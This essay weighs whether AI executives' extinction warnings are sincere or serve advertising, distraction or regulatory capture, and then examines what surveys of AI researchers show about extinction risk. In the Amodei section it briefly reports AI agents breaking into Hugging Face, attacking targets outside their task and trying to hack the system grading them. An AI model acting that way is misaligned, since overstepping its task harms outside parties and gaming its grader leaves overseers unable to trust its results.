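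People who say that catastrophe is far off have made predictions that others can check. Narayanan's view of machine creativity has already held up poorly, while his view that economic change will be slow has held up well so far. That record is better evidence of how accurate his next prediction will be than the fact that he has a book contract.

Conflicts of interest matter most for the claim that ordinary safeguards will be enough, because the people who know most about the safeguards often sell the product. A bank can show an inspector that its backups are disconnected, but when an AI company says its test environment is secure, outsiders should give that little weight until an independent tester has tried to break out of it.

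Huang would probably oppose a slowdown whether or not it made people safer, so his opposition is hardly evidence either way. His argument may still be right, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who don't run a chip company, make a version of it. Whether China would keep racing if American companies slowed down depends on Chinese policy, regardless of Nvidia's financial interests.

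## Alarming accounts of AI and whose interests they serve

An *alarming narrative* is an account in which advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Nvidia sells AI chips, so its opposition to a slowdown is easy to explain. It is harder to explain why the head of an AI company would warn of catastrophe and ask for a slowdown less than ten weeks before the company sells shares to the public.

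Dario Amodei did so on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

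Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

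Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

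### Five explanations

Amodei mentioned in September that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of *regulatory capture*, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Those are two of five common explanations for why company leaders warn of catastrophe:

| Explanation | Why leaders would warn | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A product that could end the world must be powerful | Warnings that grow when the company needs money and stress the product's power more than its faults |
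| Distraction | Talk of extinction crowds out complaints about bias, copyright and jobs | People and lawmakers who care less about present harms after hearing the warnings |
| Regulatory capture | Frightened lawmakers may write rules that suit large companies | Lobbying for rules that burden rivals, or for weak rules that forestall strong ones |
| Sincere belief formed in a close community | Leaders learned the fear from friends and colleagues | A fear that is older than the company, changes little with events and rarely spreads outside the circle |
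| Sincere belief formed by good evidence | Leaders have seen what the models do | Warnings that follow particular events and persuade people with no ties to the companies |

A leader can fit several rows at once, for example by sincerely fearing AI and also noticing that the fear attracts investors.

### The critics' case

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) is the most detailed study of how companies and newspapers turned a chatbot into a sensation. Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, read the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent people in technology, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and identified four building blocks of the hype.

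In what Bareis calls *strategic ignorance*, companies presented a program that predicts likely words as a source of knowledge, as OpenAI did with the invitation "Ask me anything!" *The weird and eerie* is the thrill of a machine behaving badly, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. *The battle* turns competition between large companies into a show. *Crossing the line of the normal* is the promise of either salvation or apocalypse, and Bareis includes the open letters of 2023 in this category. He argues that the letters silenced questions about who owns the models, the data and the computers. The people building the systems became the authorities on the systems' dangers, and none of the companies paused development.

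The study is good evidence that frightening stories about chatbots drew attention to them. It doesn't measure the silencing, which would require counting articles about ownership before and after the letters. Some of its details also fit poorly with the idea that the companies had a plan. Bareis found that the Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. He also reports that large technology companies lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement of May 2023, had helped to draft the bill.

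In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have a strategy of filling the debate with talk of harms that have not happened yet, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm from automated decisions. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States.

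The timing is suggestive, but a company would not have paid for what happened next. The final AI Act added duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. When the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act in November 2025, it cited competitiveness, not extinction.

Kayser-Bril also says that the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 ignored it. That is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who signed the letter and founded xAI in the same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and Amodei still says a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were so weak that researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones.

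Geoff Mulgan, a former adviser to the British government, argues that AI companies face a contradiction. To raise capital, they must say their technology will transform the world, but if it will, voters may ask why private companies should control it. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) lists seven moves companies use to escape this contradiction: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. In his account, companies amplify by issuing vague statements about the end of humanity every few years, and feint by calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

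Mulgan reports that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 at the federal level. Those figures support his point about power, but a company can evidently fight regulation without frightening anyone, and reassuring people is the simpler way to do it. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, spent years ridiculing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

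The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for a wider "narrative capture". He argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists now assume the people who make AI must know best how dangerous it is. He thinks the supposed geniuses have come to believe the myth too. This is a good criticism of interviewers who don't ask for reasons. But the warnings Ball recounts include those of Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom ran an AI company, so the industry can't have imposed the story alone.

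### Do extinction stories distract people?

The claim about distraction is the easiest of the five to test on the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

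Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about extinction, immediate harms or benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

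The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

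These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since people answered right after reading five. They also can't show what happens in institutions, where attention is scarcer. A parliamentary committee that spends an hour on extinction has one hour less for facial recognition, even though a person can worry about both at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

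*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that fear of extinction diverts policy attention and money from surveillance, bias and the concentration of computing power. Researchers could test this by counting hearings and grants over time. A letter sent to the US Senate on 16 September 2026 is some evidence against it. The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. They cited catastrophic risk as a reason for binding rules, and also asked Congress to attend to the safety of children who use chatbots. In this case, fear of catastrophe brought consumer groups and extinction campaigners together, though a single letter doesn't show how senators spend their time.

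### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the stories about advertising, distraction and capture are all plainly false. He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

As examples of concern among outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely. Bengio has spent most of his career at a university. Both men began warning about AI only after decades of building neural networks, so neither a company's interests nor early involvement in internet forums explains their views well. Alexander mentions that LeCun, who shared the Turing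 Award with them, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This argument shows that people can come to fear AI without profiting from it, but not that Sam Altman fears it for the same reasons as Bengio.

The argument from the leaders' past depends on the record, which is unusually good for Amodei. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, he joined Yudkowsky and three others to discuss MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the edited transcript of that discussion.

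Yudkowsky described an AI that has always made people happy because that was its only way to make them smile. Once it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake, and that there might be "some correlation between the AI being safe" and its working at all. MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements lists Amodei among those who found this class of failures implausible.

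So Amodei was discussing the danger before he had any job in AI, as Alexander says, but he was telling Yudkowsky that the warnings were overdrawn, not giving "the exact same warnings" himself. This makes the record more useful, because he later changed his mind and may have had a reason. By 2016 he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can cause accidents. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei, by then at OpenAI, worried about whether a growing number of AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

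The New Yorker, which Alexander also quotes, reported that Amodei hired a policy adviser that year who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. The coordination Amodei asked for in September 2026 closely resembles that proposal, so he can't have invented the idea to sell shares.

His early record doesn't rule out that the sale affected when he spoke, or how loudly. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the summer's acceleration had just happened, and a person who feared such things would have spoken then even if Anthropic had no shares to sell.

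Alexander's remaining argument is the weakest, because companies sometimes do stupid things. Warnings of extinction do make odd advertisements. A bank may want a more powerful agent, but not one that attacks strangers' computers, and Amodei volunteered that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Investors are a more promising audience for such warnings than customers. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's repeated observation that Altman's talk of world-ending technology is a very good sales pitch. Such a pitch can also backfire later. Talk of extinction may have helped companies raise money in 2023, but by December 2026 it had also helped produce three bills in Congress that would let the government block their models.

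### Believers who founded companies

David Karpf, who has analysed the manifestos of technology executives for years, accepts that the people inside AI companies believe their own warnings, but he doesn't think that is a reason for anyone else to believe them. He writes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. He thinks they have talked one another into extreme conclusions, and that publicity for the companies is a by-product.

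The 2013 meeting supports part of this. MIRI described Amodei and two other participants, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, as members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Amodei. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy and married Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

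But a belief that someone learned from friends can still be true, and the argument in the transcript came from the same circle. Karpf's explanation also does not easily account for Hinton or Arvind Narayanan, neither of whom got their worries about AI from LessWrong. Narayanan thinks catastrophe is far off but wants governments to consider limiting AI that builds AI.

Like Amodei, some other founders worried about AI's dangers before they started their companies. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

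This suggests that the belief helped to produce the companies, rather than the other way around. Someone who expects AI to amount to little has no reason to start a company to build superintelligence, and someone certain that it will kill everyone has a strong reason not to. That leaves people who think AI will be immensely powerful and dangerous, and that they will handle it better than whoever else would build it. Such people would both warn about AI and race to build it, without any conspiracy. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since hardly anyone without these beliefs would have founded such a company.

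In his November essay, Amodei calls this reasoning a "Race to the Top," in which a careful company that succeeds commercially will push its competitors to copy its precautions. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

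A person who holds this theory has a moral reason to win customers and raise capital, so a sincere believer and an ordinary ambitious executive would behave alike most of the time. They would differ only when caution would mean losing the company's lead. Karpf (2026) points to one such choice in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei could answer that Anthropic needs capital to stay ahead, which is consistent with his theory but also convenient for him. But Anthropic has also delayed a major stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Rivals can use those weeks to catch up, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than either essay.

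### What companies asked lawmakers for

If companies used fear to capture regulators, their lobbying should show it. They might want either rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't comply or weak rules that keep stronger ones away.

| Measure | What companies did | Does it fit excluding rivals? | Does it fit keeping rules weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US licensing agency | Altman asked for one in 2023, then in 2025 warned senators against requiring approval before release | At first | Later |
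| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then gave cautious support | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | No | Yes for OpenAI, less for Anthropic |
| A draft federal bill (October 2026) | Anthropic circulated it among lawmakers | Unclear | Yes |
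| A legal waiting period (November 2026) | Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days | Possibly | No |

SB 1047 would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and made developers liable for some disasters. Few start-ups would have reached that threshold, so the bill would have done little to protect large companies from smaller competitors. Most of the large companies fought it. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

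SB 53, which became law a year later, asks for less. Developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, already published much of this, so the law would change little for it and would make competitors do the same. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also sets duties by developer size. One of its sponsors said it would cover only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of these measures would do much to keep start-ups out of the market.

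The leaked draft is the strongest evidence for capture in its weaker form. Politico published it on 16 October, five weeks after Amodei's first essay. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model and, if passed, could forestall stronger laws. By early December, thinking that nothing else could pass looked like a poor excuse for a company that sincerely wanted strict rules to circulate a weak bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

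Amodei's November proposals were stricter than the draft. They include outside audits, evaluators inside companies and the waiting period, and Parekh describes them as a federal minimum that states could exceed. But Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 Amodei wants in law. A company that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't, so one would expect a shorter voluntary delay even from someone sincere, though one would also expect it from a company that wants credit for a minor gesture. Whether Anthropic lobbies for the full 60 days when Congress considers a bill will help show which explanation is right.

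Karpf questions the plan to put evaluators inside companies, asking who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator on a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He adds that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators too, which answers that objection but not the one about salaries.

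The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate wanted the government to set the standards and require independent audits, and Congress to let states set stricter rules. These are the measures a company would be least likely to choose. The groups also wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

### People who live by the alarm

Campaigners, authors and nonprofits have interests too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a milder title would probably have sold fewer copies. If Congress requires evaluators inside every leading company, organisations such as METR will have more work and influence.

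Money doesn't explain how the best-known campaigners started. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and concluded only later that it would probably be a disaster. Nobody was paying people to worry about AI then. Money also doesn't explain why Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, since he risked most of his family's wealth by leaving. In November 2025 he publicly moved his forecast for powerful AI later than the date in *AI 2027*, the scenario that had made his nonprofit famous, even though the change was awkward for the nonprofit's reputation.

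Interests are more likely to affect the field through selection, as they do in AI companies. If researchers who decide that AI is safe leave or lose their grants, a safety organisation will be slow to report good news, however sincere the remaining staff are.

Interests can also make people too fond of a convenient argument. In August 2026, members of Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which offers ideas for slowing American AI companies. They argued that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. If so, the main objection to their proposal is much weaker. They acknowledged spending only "the better part of a week" on the proposals. Whether they are right about China depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models,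 which people with no stake in a slowdown could investigate.

The critics need the same scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, which compete with warnings of extinction for attention, so it benefits if people see those warnings as a trick, though that doesn't make Kayser-Bril's dates wrong.

### Which explanations survive, and for whom

The record is most consistent with Amodei being sincere. His friends probably taught him to take the subject seriously, but his fear grew after 2013, and his September essay relied on events that outsiders can examine. Those events are much stronger evidence for his warning that companies can lose control of AI agents than for any particular probability of extinction. Advertising may explain some of the timing and volume of his warnings, and the weaker form of capture remains a reasonable explanation for his company's draft bill.

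Altman also worried about AI before he had anything to sell, but his requests to lawmakers changed as OpenAI grew, so commercial interest explains his policy positions better than it explains his fears. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014 and, unlike most of the industry, supported SB 1047. He also signed a call for a pause while starting a competing company, so his record is consistent with both sincere concern and rivalry. Sincere belief and selection explain campaigners' alarm better than money does. Alarming accounts may still distract institutions, but nobody has shown that any of these people intended that.

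The companies' self-interest shows much more clearly in the remedies they propose than in their warnings. Amodei feared AI before Anthropic existed, but his plan for dealing with it would leave Anthropic in the lead. A senator could therefore take his warning seriously and still ask someone else to write the bill.

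## What surveys of AI researchers can and cannot show

Surveys seem to differ on how many experts share Amodei's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described one in which half the AI researchers gave AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something comparable. University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation surveyed a larger group and titled its account *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

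The two surveys asked different questions, so both results can be accurate. Neither shows that experts agree on how dangerous AI is.

### What AI Impacts asked and found

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, ran the first survey. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave, which other studies still used as a benchmark in November 2026.

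"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey sent to about 20,000 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 percent took part, or 2,778 people.

Respondents answered two kinds of question about extinction. First, they all estimated how likely various long-run outcomes would be once machines could outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5 percent. Each person also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. Half gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power (median 5 percent). Of the rest, some gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control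 advanced AI (median 10 percent), and others the probability that it would happen within 100 years (median 5 percent). Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers to the first direct question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

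Many individuals were unsure too. About two-thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one. The view closest to a consensus was that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, which would also serve the interests of people who depend on research grants.

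Views on policy may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent, so the result does not show whether the 5 percent median has changed.

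### How wording changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median estimate was 10 percent for the question about losing control and 5 percent for the general question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference most likely comes from the wording. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when they can picture how it would happen. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question should have lowered the estimates of people who thought extinction might come later, but the median stayed at 5 percent.

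Forecasts of dates changed even more with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. For tasks, the 50 percent point was 17 years away when respondents estimated a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they estimated a probability for a given year.

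Some people who answer "5 percent" may only mean "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested this with college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction was a few percent when they were asked for a percentage, but it fell below one in a million when they could answer in odds and were shown the odds of some rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might change their answers less, but their 5 percent is still not a precise measurement.

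Reporting can also change what a figure means. The institute said that the average member of its expert panel saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, a reader objected that members had predicted what share of the panel would later choose the "rapid" description, not how likely rapid progress was.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey of national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, is easy to misread in a similar way. It found that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. This result doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because one expert might set that threshold at 1 percent and another at 30 percent.

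### How likely it is and what worries people most

The UCL team, led by Cian O'Donovan, used an open question to ask researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, then sorted thousands of written answers by hand. Only 3 percent of the researchers put existential risks first.

Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 5 percent chance and is certain that AI already spreads misinformation. That researcher can truthfully tell AI Impacts "5 percent" and UCL "misinformation". If every AI researcher thought this way, journalists could report both that the typical expert sees a 1 in 20 chance of extinction and that no expert names it as the main worry. Worry also depends on how soon something might happen and whether the person can do anything about it.

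The UCL result shows that 97 percent of researchers named something other than extinction first. It does not show that they are unconcerned about extinction, although the title of the team's account suggests this. The team wrote that the value of the answers did not lie in their predictive power.

The result still casts some doubt on how firmly researchers hold their estimates. We might expect someone who seriously believed in a 5 percent chance of extinction within 100 years to worry about it more than almost anything else. Some researchers who gave that number may not have thought through what it implies.

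The researchers UCL surveyed were fairly optimistic in their other answers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two roughly equal, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Researchers could give these answers and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster, as the optimists in AI Impacts' survey showed. The UCL team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, before the release of models that reason at length before answering.

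### How the groups compare

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers from AI safety and related fields, all attendees of a summit on existential security, gave their own estimates in February 2026.

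| Group | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause the same | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
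| AI experts, 2022 | Same as the superforecasters | 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | Same as the superforecasters | 2100 | 4.75% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | Before 2100 | 25% |

The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters', but part of that gap comes from differences in the questions. A future in which AI rules over billions of living people counts as a disaster in the safety-leader and AI Impacts surveys, but not in the tournament. The dates also matter, because the tournament ended before most people had used ChatGPT. Superforecasters and AI experts are easier to compare because they answered the same question in the same year, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

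People easily lose track of these details. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticised Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10 percent "within the next decade", but then described it as a forecast for 2030, cutting the period from ten years to about four.

### Whose forecasts have done better

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in 2100 yet, but some of the same people also made forecasts whose dates have passed. In 2025 the institute reviewed these and found that both groups in its tournament had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all topics. The review found no clear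 link between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-run risk they expected.

Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than experts do on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

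The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised another test in which the institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The most confident quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and the least confident quarter gave 30 percent. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026, about 14 years before the deadline. Solving a Millennium Prize problem had also been among the few tasks that AI Impacts' respondents did not expect to be feasible within ten years.

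Together, the proof and the Olympiad result suggest that people who expected rapid progress have recently been better at predicting what AI can do, though one early success doesn't make 30 percent an unreasonable estimate. These people may not be better at predicting whether AI will kill anyone, because that also depends on how people design, control and use it. They could still be far too worried, or not worried enough, about extinction.

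### Who answers

Fifteen percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that many researchers who see little danger never opened the survey.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers such criticisms by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. One analysis of response rates would predict that only about 10 percent of people would respond to a survey sent to more than 20,000. Grace also compared the people who answered with those who did not. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but gave higher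 estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation probably lowered the overall estimate.

These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. Suppose that 40 percent of respondents gave extinction less than a 5 percent chance, and that 52 percent of nonrespondents would have done the same. The median for the two groups combined would then fall below 5 percent. Comparing where people studied can't rule out a 12-point difference between the groups.

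The survey is much better evidence for the weaker claim that people beyond a handful of campaigners take the danger seriously. Roughly a thousand published AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which is enough to establish that claim even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought extinction impossible.

The UCL survey had a response rate of about 4 percent. According to Grace's FAQ, the researchers also apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers and did not report measuring the bias from people who did not respond. Grace was criticising a rival survey, but anyone can compare the response rates.

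Selection can have a far larger effect when the respondents are people who chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' first direct question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. The slightly different question and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction probably also worry about it more than most.

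Expert panels can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Such a panel can help rank the dangers, but it can't show whether AI researchers in general think the dangers are serious, because people who didn't think so would rarely have chosen that work. Few of the experts worked for frontier AI companies, though (nine of the 227 who gave an employer).

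Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not represent all informed people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. What people expect from AI affects whether they enter the field, just as it affects whether they found AI companies.

### Whether familiarity makes people worry

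If worried people had disproportionately answered AI Impacts' survey, removing them should lower the median. Grace tested this by including only respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or very little thought, and their median was also 5 percent. Only about one in ten respondents called the subject a particular interest.

This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners distorted the result, but it also makes the result less informative, because the lowest category included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject. If one of them answered "5 percent", they may have meant only that the chance was small and that they didn't know how small.

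Respondents who had thought about the subject more gave higher estimates. Similarly, Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that, among 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) Only 21 percent of the 111 had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

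One explanation is that people who meet the arguments find them stronger than they expected, as Yoshua Bengio did after years of playing them down. If so, the opinions of the better informed deserve more weight. The other explanation is self-selection. People who already worry about AI will read more about it, while those who find the first argument silly will stop there and never learn the vocabulary. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" may then be a sign of worry more than a cause of it.

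The 2022 tournament is some evidence against a simple version of the learning explanation. Its participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, and the superforecasters barely changed their estimates. They may have been stubborn or the arguments may have been weak, but unfamiliarity with the arguments can't have been the main reason for their low figure. A better test would be to choose researchers at random, pay some of them to study the best arguments on both sides, and compare their estimates with those of the rest a year later.

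### Whether estimates follow interests

If money determined what researchers think, those in industry should differ clearly from those in universities. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, both groups' median estimates of extinction risk were at least 5 percent. People in industry therefore don't typically dismiss the danger, though one group's median could still be well above the other's. "Industry" also includes many companies with little to gain from either a slowdown or a race.

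Employers seem to matter more for forecasts of how fast AI will advance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the institute's expert panel also expected slower progress than company leaders, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

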